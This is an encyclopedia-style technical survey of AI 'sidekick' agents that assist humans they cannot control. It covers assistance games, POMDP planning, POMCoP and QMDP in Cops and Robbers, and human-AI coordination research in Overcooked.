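# AI sidekicks: helping a human whose actions the AI cannot control

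## What an AI sidekick is and how the problem is stated formally

An AI sidekick is an artificial agent that shares a task with a human and chooses only its own actions and messages. The word comes from video games, whose designers often want a computer-controlled companion that can play alongside a person, but the same arrangement appears in household robotics, building games, chess advice and telephone support. In each case, the sidekick is meant to help the human achieve a goal, usually without knowing exactly what that goal is.

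Macindoe's MIT doctoral thesis, *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (2013), gives an example from the game *Lara Croft and the Guardian of Light*. In the two-player version, one player might throw a spear into a wall so that the other can jump onto it, reach a ledge and let down a rope. For the single-player version, the studio, Crystal Dynamics, removed the second character instead of having an AI control it, and redesigned the game. Macindoe takes this as a sign that a controller for that character would have been hard to build. It would have had to work out from the player's movements which of several solutions the player had in mind, and then fit its own moves to that solution.

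A sidekick can act on the shared world, for instance by opening a door or laying a block. It can also wait and watch, which takes time but gives it evidence about the human's plan, and in many designs it can send messages. It cannot choose or cancel the human's actions. Some sidekicks can only send messages. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an adviser whose human remains free to choose any action, so advice changes the world only through the human's choices. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the sidekick chooses between doing nothing, hinting at an action and helping the user remember.

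A sidekick is easily confused with shared control (also called shared autonomy), in which input from a human and an AI produces a single command for one machine, such as a drone or a robot arm. In the usual design, a copilot program receives the human's command and sends the machine its own version, with a tuning parameter that limits how far that version can depart from the original. The copilot in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is more restrained, replacing the human's command only when its own has a higher expected value under every goal the human might have. Even this copilot can override the human, which a sidekick cannot do. A sidekick that foresees a blunder can only change the situation in which the human chooses or say something.

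For the same reason, sidekicks fit badly on the ten-level scale of automation reproduced in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The scale measures how much of a single decision the machine takes over, from offering no assistance to deciding everything and ignoring the human. But a sidekick task involves two sets of decisions, and the AI may have full authority over one and none over the other.

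### Folding the human into the world

The formal treatment starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of one agent making decisions step by step. At each step the world is in some state s, a complete description of everything that matters for the decision. In a simple chasing game, the state is the position of every character. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, normally with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Macindoe suggests reading 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the human gets bored and stops playing.

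An MDP has one decision-maker and a sidekick task has two. The way round this is to treat the human's decision as one more thing that the world does in response to the sidekick. Write θ for the human's goal and π_θ for the policy that a human with that goal follows. In one round the sidekick takes action a in state s, which brings the world to an intermediate state s′. The human looks at s′ and takes the action π_θ(s′), which brings the world to s″, where the sidekick must decide again. The probability of getting from s to s″ is therefore

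T(s, a, s″) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(s″ | s′, π_θ(s′)),

where the sum runs over every intermediate state s′. (If the human's policy is partly random, the second factor averages over the actions it might produce.) For planning purposes a human who walks to the door is now no different from a ball that rolls down a slope. Both are probabilities of a next state.

In the formula, the sidekick's action a appears only in the first factor, where it helps determine s′, the situation the human will face. The sidekick cannot change the human's policy π_θ. Messages work the same way, provided that the state records them. Macindoe points out that the state must include the sidekick's last action, because otherwise the modelled human could not react to it.

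If the sidekick knew θ, this would be an ordinary MDP, and textbook methods would solve it. It does not, so the right model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe the situation as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same states. At the start of each episode the sidekick lands in one of them and cannot tell which. What it has instead is a belief, a probability for each possible goal, and it revises the belief by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

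new belief in θ = (old belief in θ) × (probability that a human with goal θ would take that action) ÷ Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that two goals start out equally likely and the human steps left. If a human with the first goal would do so 90% of the time and a human with the second 30% of the time, belief in the first goal rises from 50% to 75%.

That calculation requires the human's entire policy, because it includes the probability that the human would have taken the same step with the other goal. A step to the left, for example, is no evidence about the goal if the human would have gone left with either one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence on the policy as a distinctive feature of such problems.

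A POMDP policy chooses actions based on beliefs, so it can take into account what an action will reveal. For example, the Cops and Robbers sidekick can use a turn to ask which robber the human is after. Asking doesn't move anyone on the board, so it helps only if the answer improves later moves.

### Assistance games and best responses

Much recent work states the problem as a game. In an assistance game, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it, a human H and a sidekick R act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). The reward depends on a goal parameter θ that only the human can see. Chance draws θ and the starting state from a known distribution, and the two then act for T steps. A pair of policies has a joint return, the discounted reward the pair can expect:

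J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ], summed over t = 1 to T.

The human's policy may depend on θ, but the sidekick's may depend only on the history of states and actions, which is all it has observed.

If the human's policy is fixed, the best response to it is the sidekick policy that maximizes J. Finding it means solving a POMDP, because the human's moves become part of how the world behaves, θ becomes the part of the state that the sidekick doesn't observe, and the sidekick is the only decision-maker left.

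The game formulation is still useful because it leaves open what the human should do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents this as its main difference from the work of Fern and colleagues, who treat the human as part of the environment. A human who is a player has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.51, and the robot starts with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human who acts as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is above one half, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the human's output is worth only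 1.00, but the robot infers that the preference is close to even and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain about 4 from the robot's output, a strategy that no analysis would find if it fixed the human's policy beforehand.

### Two ways to predict the human

Everything so far assumes a human model, the policy that the designers use in place of π_θ. *CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) states that an AI can hardly help without knowing how the human will act.

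The most common model is the Boltzmann-rational human, who usually picks the best action but sometimes a worse one. The designers compute Q(a, s, θ), the total value that a human with goal θ can expect after taking action a in state s, and set the probability of each action proportional to exp(K·Q). The constant K sets how reliable the human is. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the human chooses the better one 73% of the time when K = 1 and about 95% when K = 3, while K = 0 makes the choice random. The model needs no data about people, only a solved planning problem for each goal. It also makes some odd predictions. If a builder can place a block in any of nine equivalent spots or in one different but equally good spot, a naive Boltzmann model counts ten separate actions and gives the nine equivalent spots a combined probability of 90%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids this by treating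 placements that differ only by a shift or a rotation as the same. The designers must also decide what the human expects of the sidekick. Nguyen and colleagues compute Q on the assumption that the sidekick will make the ideal reply to whatever the human does, so their model human places a good deal of trust in a sidekick that may not deserve it.

The alternative is behaviour cloning, which learns to predict a person's actions from recordings of people acting. Fern and colleagues use the simplest form, which estimates the probability of an action from how often the user took it in that state with that goal. Neural networks can make these predictions when there are too many states to count, and the Minecraft building sidekick learned from a human model of this sort. Cloning can pick up habits that no theory of rationality predicts, such as a user's preference for one of two equally short routes.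 But counts need many observations to become accurate, and recordings of people working alone don't show how they react to help. Fern and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their sidekick starts from a Boltzmann model, which they enter as imaginary past observations, and real observations gradually outweigh it.

### What each assumption about the human costs

The designers' assumptions about the human also determine how hard the planning problem is. Macindoe's least computationally demanding option is to assume that the human follows one of a known set of policies, even if the sidekick cannot tell which. The planning problem is then a POMDP, and finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the task has a fixed length. Solving problems in this class takes only a moderate amount of memory, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves them all in reasonable time. Without a limit on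 length, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case.

Fern and colleagues proved that the sidekick problem is PSPACE-complete, and so no easier than POMDPs in general, even when the goal is the only hidden thing and the world itself contains no chance. A general POMDP without chance is only NP-complete, but the sidekick problem remains harder because the human is unpredictable. Their proof relies on a human whose actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, a kind of case they call "pathological". Someone clicking through folders towards a file usually reveals the destination early. They therefore also studied a version in which the human is competent, accepts help whenever it is useful and loses nothing when the help is not useful. In this version, a short-sighted rule does almost as well as a helper who knows the goal from the start. Its expected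 shortfall is no larger than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal was to begin with.

A stronger assumption is that the human and sidekick have agreed beforehand on the best joint plan. This makes the task a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents with different information pursue one reward. Optimal planning for Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier than the general case because θ is the only private information, so the pair's problem reduces to a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of world state and goal. However, the single planner in this POMDP must choose, at every step, a complete table of what the human would do under each goal. Even with only three possible human actions and ten goals, there are 3¹⁰,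 or 59,049, possible tables.

If the human and sidekick can also have different rewards, the problem becomes a partially observable stochastic game, a model hardly anyone uses to build sidekicks. Optimal planning in such a game is at least as hard as NEXP with an NP oracle (a device that answers any NP question in one step).

Nearly all practical work assumes that the human's policy is known, which is the least believable option but takes little computation. Macindoe concedes that the assumption is strong and suggests some ways to read it. The human may have announced a strategy in advance and given up the right to change it. Or the model may describe an imaginary partner, either an ideal player or a weak one whose mistakes the sidekick should expect to cover, and the designer hopes that a plan made for this partner will still be reasonable with a real one. The second reading is closer to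 what designers do. Nothing in the mathematics supports the hope, and only trials with people can test it.

### How the framing developed

Fern and colleagues introduced the "assistant POMDP", with the user's goal as its hidden state, in the first, shorter version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007). In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), Fern and Tadepalli named the model the hidden-goal MDP and worked out its complexity. They had in mind a person who could finish the job alone and would stick to one goal.

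Nguyen and colleagues dropped both conditions to fit the model to video games. In their game, Collaborative Ghostbuster, a human shepherd shoots ghosts in a maze and the sidekick, a dog, can only round them up. The ghosts flee from anyone nearby, so a lone shepherd mostly chases them in circles. The player may also change targets. In the dog's model, the human keeps to the current ghost 80% of the time and switches 20% of the time. Twenty graduate students played five levels twice, once with the AI dog and once with a dog that a researcher controlled, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, they rated the AI as good as the human-controlled dog or better more than half the time. The fourth level contained a path that could have led to any of the three ghosts. The AI dog initially treated them as equally likely targets and lost several turns before it settled on the right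 one. On the fifth, pairs with the AI took 4.3% more turns on average. The trial was small and its players came from a single school, but matching a human who knew the game well was a hard test.

Macindoe's thesis, from the same group of collaborators, then added sidekicks that ask questions and act to gather information, in worlds where more than the human's goal may be hidden. Experiments with the earlier models had left this out.

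A separate line of work came from robot soccer and multi-agent systems. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged the field to build agents that can join teammates they have never met and that nobody can reprogram. These teammates are mostly machines, but the agent cannot control them, just as a sidekick cannot control its human. To compare such agents fairly, the paper proposed removing a random member from a working team, putting each candidate in the empty place in turn, and comparing the scores. In one of its examples, two agents take turns at three slot machines. The better-informed agent may use all three, while its teammate may use only the two worse ones and always picks whichever has paid best so far. The informed agent sometimes has to consider playing one of the worse machines for a turn to show its teammate which of the two is worth playing.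 *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies this kind of influence.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes coordination between a human and an AI as "vertical", because the human's preferences take priority, and contrasts it with "horizontal" coordination between parties who each have a claim. If the AI is aligned, meaning that its preferences are what the human intends, the two have a pure common interest, and the problems of bargaining and broken promises largely disappear. An assistance game assumes this common interest by giving both players the same reward, so it offers no guidance to a designer whose sidekick is pursuing something else.

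### Four questions to ask of any sidekick

Within this frame, sidekicks differ in what they can do, what is hidden from them, and how their designers model the human. The dog in Collaborative Ghostbuster can move but not speak, while an adviser can only speak. The human's goal is usually hidden, but the adviser in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* must also infer the human's biases, and the sidekick in *More Than Irrational* cannot see the limits of the user's memory. Designers may derive the human's policy by assuming the human is nearly rational, learn it from recordings, or mix the two.

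What a sidekick study shows depends on what it measured and which baseline it used. A comparison with the human alone shows whether the sidekick helps at all. A pair of ordinary humans is a tougher standard, and an expert human helper, which Nguyen and colleagues used, is tougher still. Laidlaw and colleagues report both the lone human and the expert. Studies can easily leave out a fourth baseline, the AI alone. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which human–AI combinations did not, on average, beat the better of the two working separately. This comparison is meaningless for the ghost-hunting dog, which cannot shoot, but it matters for a chess adviser that could have played the game itself.

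## The Cops and Robbers sidekick: when to act, wait or ask

*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) describes a sidekick for a small pursuit game called Cops and Robbers. The human and the sidekick are both cops in a building full of twisting corridors. They win by catching a robber as quickly as they can, and it takes two cops to overpower a robber. The cops move one after the other, and then the robbers move. When a cop is within two squares, a robber runs in the direction that takes it furthest from the nearest cop, so a lone cop mostly chases it around the building. To catch it, the pair have to close off its escape routes from both sides.

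The sidekick can see the whole board, and the only thing it doesn't know is which robber the human is after. The rules allow any robber as the target, but the designers assumed that players would rather choose one than have the sidekick force one on them. On its turn, the sidekick can move one square, pass, or ask the human which robber to aim for. Asking uses up the sidekick's turn, and answering uses up the human's.

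One-way doors make mistakes hard to undo. In an example from Macindoe's thesis, the sidekick stands at a door that leads west, towards a cyan robber, while a red robber is to the east. The human steps south, which fits either target. If the sidekick goes through the door and the human wanted red, the sidekick has to take the long way round. If it waits a turn and the human then turns west, the human must be after cyan, assuming reasonable competence, and the sidekick can safely go through. Waiting has a smaller penalty than asking, but it helps only if the human's next move happens to reveal the target.

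### How POMCoP plans

POMCoP chooses its moves with an algorithm called POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning), from Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. Exact methods for POMDPs must account for every possible belief, and the number of histories to consider grows exponentially with the length of the plan. POMCP samples possible futures instead. It needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The simulator can be a black box, because the planner never uses the probabilities inside it. In principle, the game's engine could serve as the simulator if programmers could reset it to any position with little computation.

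For a sidekick, the simulator also has to model the human. A state in Cops and Robbers includes the human's target as well as everyone's position. Given a state and an action, the simulator carries out the sidekick's move, samples the human's move from the model for the current target, and then moves the robbers. Each robber has its own human model. In the thesis's main version, the modelled human takes the shortest path to the target 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. At each step, the human also has a 10% chance of switching to a new target.

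The planner stores its belief as a collection of complete states, called particles. If the human is after red in 600 of 1,000 particles, the planner's belief that the human is after red is 60%. To choose a move, the planner simulates thousands of games from the current position. Each game starts from a particle drawn at random, so the human is after red in about 60% of them.

The planner collects the results in a tree of histories. A history is a sequence such as "passed, saw the human go west, moved north". For each history h, the tree holds N(h), the number of imaginary games that have passed through it, and V(h), the average total reward that followed. Within the tree, the planner tries the action a with the highest value of

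V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) ÷ N(ha)),

where ha is the history h followed by a. The first term favours actions that have done well so far and the second favours actions that the planner has rarely tried, with the constant c setting the balance. Untried actions go first. When a game runs off the edge of the tree, the planner adds one new node and finishes the game with quick, largely random moves. (Macindoe made moves that brought the sidekick closer to the human's target twice as likely at this stage.) It then updates the averages along the path. Once the simulations are finished, the sidekick makes the move with the best average.

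Questions have value in the search because the tree branches on what the sidekick would observe. Imaginary games that pass through "asked, heard red" are nearly all games in which the human wants red, so the search below that point can find a good plan for catching red. After an uninformative move, games with different targets stay in the same branch, and the planner has to find one next move that suits the mix of targets. The averages therefore include the benefit of asking, or of waiting to see what the human does, without any special rule for questions. Silver and Veness proved that, given a correct belief and a suitable c, the estimated values converge on the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows.

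After the real move, the planner updates its particles. It draws an old particle, runs the simulator on it with the action the sidekick actually took, and keeps the new state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. Particles whose simulated human goes elsewhere tend to be dropped, so the procedure approximates Bayes' rule. It can fail if no particle reproduces the real observation. This happened fewer than five times in all of the thesis's trials, and the program then tried to recover by drawing another 1,000 particles.

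### The QMDP rule and the price of information

The rival method is QMDP, a short cut that dates back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It is the rule behind the ghost-herding dog in CAPIR. Nguyen and colleagues first had to make their game small enough to solve. In a maze with m squares and n ghosts, the number of states grows as m^(n+2), so they divided the game into subtasks, one per ghost, each with only the human, the dog and that ghost on the board. Before play begins, CAPIR solves each subtask as an ordinary MDP. During play it updates its belief in two steps, first allowing for the chance that the human has changed targets and then applying Bayes' rule to the human's latest action. The dog then takes the action a that maximizes

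Σ b(θ) · Q(a, s, θ), summed over every target θ,

where b(θ) is the current belief in θ and Q is the value of the action if θ is the target.

This is very fast; in the thesis's trials, a QMDP sidekick chose its move in under 20 milliseconds. But each Q comes from an MDP in which the target is known, so averaging them treats the sidekick as uncertain now but certain from the next step on. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2008), a survey, notes that the resulting values are an upper bound on what any real policy can achieve. (The thesis mistakenly calls them a lower bound.) Under this rule, asking a question has a drawback and no benefit, because the sidekick is assumed to learn the answer at the next step anyway. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP as "merely incidental".

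In this invented example, there are three equally likely targets, and the sidekick stands at a one-way door that is on the right route for two of them. The right route takes 10 turns and the wrong one takes 40, so going through the door immediately takes an average of 20 turns. Asking takes 2 turns, after which the sidekick takes the right route, for a total of 12. If the human's moves will stay ambiguous for 6 turns, waiting for them to become clear and then taking the right route takes 16.

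| First move | Turns it really leads to, on average | Turns by the QMDP calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the door | 20 | 20 |
| Ask | 12 | 12 |
| Pass | 16 | 11 |

QMDP underestimates how many turns the sidekick will need if it passes. It assumes the target will be obvious next turn, so it counts one lost turn plus the right route, 1 + 10 = 11, and the sidekick passes. Next turn nothing has changed, so it passes again. It keeps passing until the human's moves reveal the target, and needs 16 turns in all. A planner that works with beliefs takes into account that passing won't reveal the target soon, so the sidekick asks.

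Macindoe and colleagues describe their QMDP sidekick differently from the example, saying that it often committed to the action that suited the most targets. Chapter 3 of Macindoe's thesis helps to reconcile the two accounts. It compares QMDP with a cruder controller that finds the most likely target and acts as if that target were certain. On the fourth and fifth maps, where doors stand between the sidekick and the robbers, the cruder controller went through a door before the human had given any sign of which target they were chasing, while QMDP waited. QMDP averages values across the possible targets, so a large loss on one can outweigh small gains on two others.

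When mistakes are easy to undo, the same averaging favours the majority. If an open corridor replaces the door in the example, a wrong step takes one turn to make and one to undo. A step towards the two targets now averages (10 + 10 + 12) ÷ 3, or about 10.7 turns, compared with 11 for passing. The sidekick therefore takes the step, and on the next turn it goes further for the same reason. If the human turns out after six turns to want the third target, the sidekick has six steps to retrace. Drifting like this takes 14 turns on average, which is better than standing still but worse than asking. The sidekick also has only an estimate of how serious a mistake would be. If its human model predicts a partner who will help to put things right, it can treat a dangerous door as if it were an open corridor.

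*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) found similar caution in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. When the best plan for the most likely goal would have put another possible goal out of reach, QMDP kept both reachable. It was safer than a method that picked one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and followed the best plan for that goal. But in the one puzzle of this kind where the program had misjudged the human's goal, QMDP failed, while the random method sometimes helped.

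### Adding questions to QMDP

Because QMDP takes very little compute, Macindoe tried two ways of extending it to decide when to ask, with 1,000 runs per controller on each of five maps. One controller looked a single step ahead, worked out how its belief would change, and used the MDP values from there on. The other measured how much the best action varied across the possible targets. If the variation exceeded a set threshold, it chose the action most likely to reduce its uncertainty. Otherwise it took the action with the most support across the targets.

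The one-step controller sometimes got stuck. On the second map, it would reach a door, calculate that going through would be terrible if it had the wrong robber in mind, and ask the human. Its calculation allowed for wrong answers, so no answer made it certain enough to go through, and it kept asking. The calculation didn't predict this because it assumed that the sidekick would stop asking after the next step.

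The disagreement controller did better, but it beat the methods that never asked on only two maps, the third and fifth. On the fifth it asked on its first turn and then followed an optimal path almost every time. While QMDP waited on that map, the human partner, a program in these trials, walked up a central corridor, and the pair ended up on a roundabout chase. On the fourth map, however, QMDP's late start happened to fit the partner's movements, and it finished slightly ahead of both controllers that asked. On the first map, which has no doors, all the controllers did about equally well. The one that asked most there tied for the best result even though it spent two turns on a question in nearly every game.

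### What the trials found

Macindoe and colleagues tested POMCoP on five maps, with 100 runs on each. It ran 50,000 simulations per move, which took less than two seconds. Its partner was a simulated user, a program standing in for the human, and this program acted randomly 10% of the time. In the thesis's version of the game, the program picks a robber at random, takes the shortest path to it and waits beside it for the sidekick. When asked for its target, it gives the correct one 90% of the time, and it never switches targets.

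POMCoP generally caught the robber sooner than QMDP did. A version of POMCoP that could not ask questions did almost as well on most maps, so talking to the human contributed only a small part of the advantage, less than the human model did.

In his thesis, Macindoe points out that the full planner had two advantages over QMDP: it could ask questions, and its human model moved by the same shortest-path rule as the simulated user. He also tested a version that couldn't ask questions and used QMDP's human model, which assumes an ideal teammate. This version behaved much like QMDP on most maps but did very badly on the second map. An ideal teammate there would often stand still and wait for the sidekick to drive the robber closer. The simulated user walked towards its target instead, and the planner took almost any movement as a sign that the user was chasing the blue robber. The sidekick then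 went through the western door and got stuck. It had also underestimated the danger of the door, because its model predicted that the human would drive the robber through to it, or might switch to the blue robber. QMDP assumed that the target was fixed, so it underestimated the danger less.

Planning over beliefs therefore brought little or no gain in this game once questions were removed and the human models were matched. The search still had a use, because QMDP could never have used the questions. But the headline comparison partly reflects a difference in human models, and the better-performing model had been given the simulated user's own way of walking.

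In Collaborative Ghostbuster, where the dog can't speak and a wrong move is easy to undo, Macindoe found no clear difference between POMCP and QMDP on either of two maps. POMCP took about 6 seconds per move on one map and 13 on the other.

QMDP-style planning could not handle a third game, Hidden Gold, because the world itself was partly hidden from both players. The human and the sidekick are pirates with an unreliable map that marks several possible treasure sites. A pirate sees a glitter only when next to or on the treasure, and both must stand on it to dig it up. Either can shout "Yarr!", which may mean a discovery or nothing at all. The sidekick has to consider what the human has probably seen as well as where the human is going. Macindoe compared POMCP with a hand-written sidekick that picked sites at random from those nobody had checked. They did about equally well on three maps. On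 the fourth, two sites lay fairly close together in the north and a third was farther away. POMCP did clearly better there because it consistently went north and checked both, while the hand-written sidekick often had to double back. However, POMCP's moves took between 7 and 14 seconds on average, and Macindoe considers more than a few milliseconds unacceptable in games.

The search performed worse on longer chases. On a map with 1,105 states and 10,000 simulations per move, POMCP caught the nearest robber in about 22 turns, close to the minimum of 18, but took 105 turns to catch the furthest, against a minimum of 44. On a map with 3,395 states, it never caught the furthest robber, even with 100,000 simulations and half a minute per move. Running several searches in parallel and combining their results helped with one robber at an intermediate distance but made no reliable difference for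 the furthest. For commercial games, Macindoe suggests planning in larger units, such as "go to that room", and leaving the steps in between to a separate navigation program.

### What real players might do differently

No real people took part in any of these trials. Earlier sidekicks had faced human players: Fern and colleagues tested theirs with people in two game-like environments, and Nguyen and colleagues had their twenty students. For Cops and Robbers the gap matters in both directions. The simulated user went on chasing its robber even when the sidekick had trapped itself and the game could no longer be won. A real player might have given up and gone after whichever robber the sidekick could still reach, in which case the trials exaggerate the cost of a wrong door. But a real player might also wander, bluff, or change plans after seeing where the sidekick was heading, and all of these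 would make the target harder to infer. (Doubts of this kind apply to simulated users generally.)

The trials also did not test whether people would put up with the questions. In the game each question takes two turns, however often the sidekick asks, and the simulated user never gets annoyed. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) offers some evidence from a simulated household, where twelve people worked with an agent that uses a language model to plan. One version of the agent decided when a message was worth sending, another never sent any, and a third had to send one before every physical action. Participants rated the selective version highest on all four survey questions, which covered whether its actions suited their intentions, how helpful and efficient it was, and how much they trusted it. These were ratings of the agent, so they do not show how much time a well-chosen question saves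 a real player.

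## Overcooked and simulated households: capable agents that work badly with people

In Cops and Robbers, the sidekick has a fair idea of how its partner moves but doesn't know which robber the partner is after. In the cooking game Overcooked, both players know the goal is to serve as many soups as possible, but the sidekick has to work out how the human plans to do that.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game Overcooked, which researchers now call Overcooked-AI. Two chefs share a small kitchen on a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, whoever did the work. At every step a chef can move one square, wait, or use whatever is in front of them,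 such as a pot or a pile of dishes, but the chefs cannot send each other messages.

The five original kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the chefs easily bump into each other. Coordination Ring is a loop where chefs going in opposite directions block each other. In Counter Circuit, a chef can carry onions all the way round, but passing them across the counter is quicker. Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef a separate room, one handier for filling pots and the other for serving. Forced Coordination also separates the chefs, but one can only pass ingredients and dishes while the other cooks and serves, so neither can make a soup alone.

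### Why self-play breeds private conventions

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced programs that beat human experts at games such as Go. An opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the program in a competitive game, but the same mistake by a partner in a shared task can ruin the plan. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI makes a move that would earn 8 points if the human replied well, but the human replies badly and the pair get 1 point, the worst possible result.

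An agent can work badly even with a partner who makes no mistakes. In an invented example, two agents train separately in a ring-shaped kitchen, and one learns to go clockwise while the other learns to go anticlockwise. When paired, they block each other and serve no soups, whereas two chefs going the same way would serve 10.

| | Clockwise partner | Anticlockwise partner |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise agent | 10 | 0 |
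| Anticlockwise agent | 0 | 10 |

Each agent works perfectly with a copy of itself, but nothing in its training showed that another convention exists. With a human who is equally likely to go either way, each would average 5 soups. An agent that waited to see which way the human went and then followed might lose one soup to the delay and serve 9 every time. Self-play doesn't favor that agent, because one that always goes the same way serves 10 soups with its copy.

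Zero-shot coordination means playing well with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. An easy way to test it is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game in which each chef sees only part of what is going on. In one kitchen, self-play agents averaged 172 points with their training partner and 36 with a partner from another run.

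### Training with a model of the human

Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play agents would do just as badly with people, and that human data would help. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games per kitchen, and used behaviour cloning to train a human model on half the recordings. They trained a sidekick as a best response to this model. On most kitchens they had to start with self-play and introduce the model gradually, because otherwise the sidekick tended to let the modelled human do all the work.

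Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. The sidekick that had trained with the human model outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its lead was significant over both plain self-play (p = 0.01) and agents trained in a population of three (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people did with each other. The researchers left out players who mostly watched the AI or got in its way. With those players included, the lead over plain self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

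In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for the human to serve from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. The sidekick trained with the human model used both pots and usually carried onions along whichever route the human had chosen.

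The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with a second cloned model reserved for testing. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by stepping out of the way of one that always took the same path to the serving counter. The cloned model couldn't learn during a game. A test with simulated users can therefore exaggerate how bad a rigid partner is, because it leaves out people's efforts to adapt.

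A human model can also do harm if the sidekick relies on it too much. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program one cloned human as its model of its partner, then paired it with the other cloned human. The two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

### Training with many different partners

Recording people is expensive, and the main alternative is to train with a varied group of artificial partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The sidekick then learned a best response to the whole fixed pool of copies. In the invented kitchen above,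 such a pool would contain both clockwise and anticlockwise partners, and waiting to see which way the partner goes would beat always going in one direction by 9 soups to 5.

The unfinished agents mattered most. With a cloned human as the test partner, the sidekick and its partner served an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained agents. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding more partners helped up to about 32 and made little difference after that.

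In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play sidekick served significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one that had trained with a cloned human. That agent was not a strong rival, because its clone was built from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play sidekick to every other agent, though its lead over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play sidekick used both pots about equally, as the human players did.

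A pool of partners helps only if some of them behave roughly as people will. Later methods try to ensure this in different ways. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to be incompatible with the existing ones without deliberately sabotaging the game. In a trial on Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only method with which people averaged more than the 3.25 they scored with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives simulated partners their own preferences, for example by rewarding or penalising them for picking up onions. It also found that models trained to imitate people reproduce only part of the range of real play, which is a reason to distrust rankings based on them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a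 model to generate new partners and adjusts it with a small amount of human data.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues reported the best human-tested result so far in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They point out that nearly all of the more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked vary the partner but not the kitchen. They vary both by training a pool of partners in randomly generated kitchens, then training the sidekick with that pool, again in random kitchens. The sidekick must also predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner.

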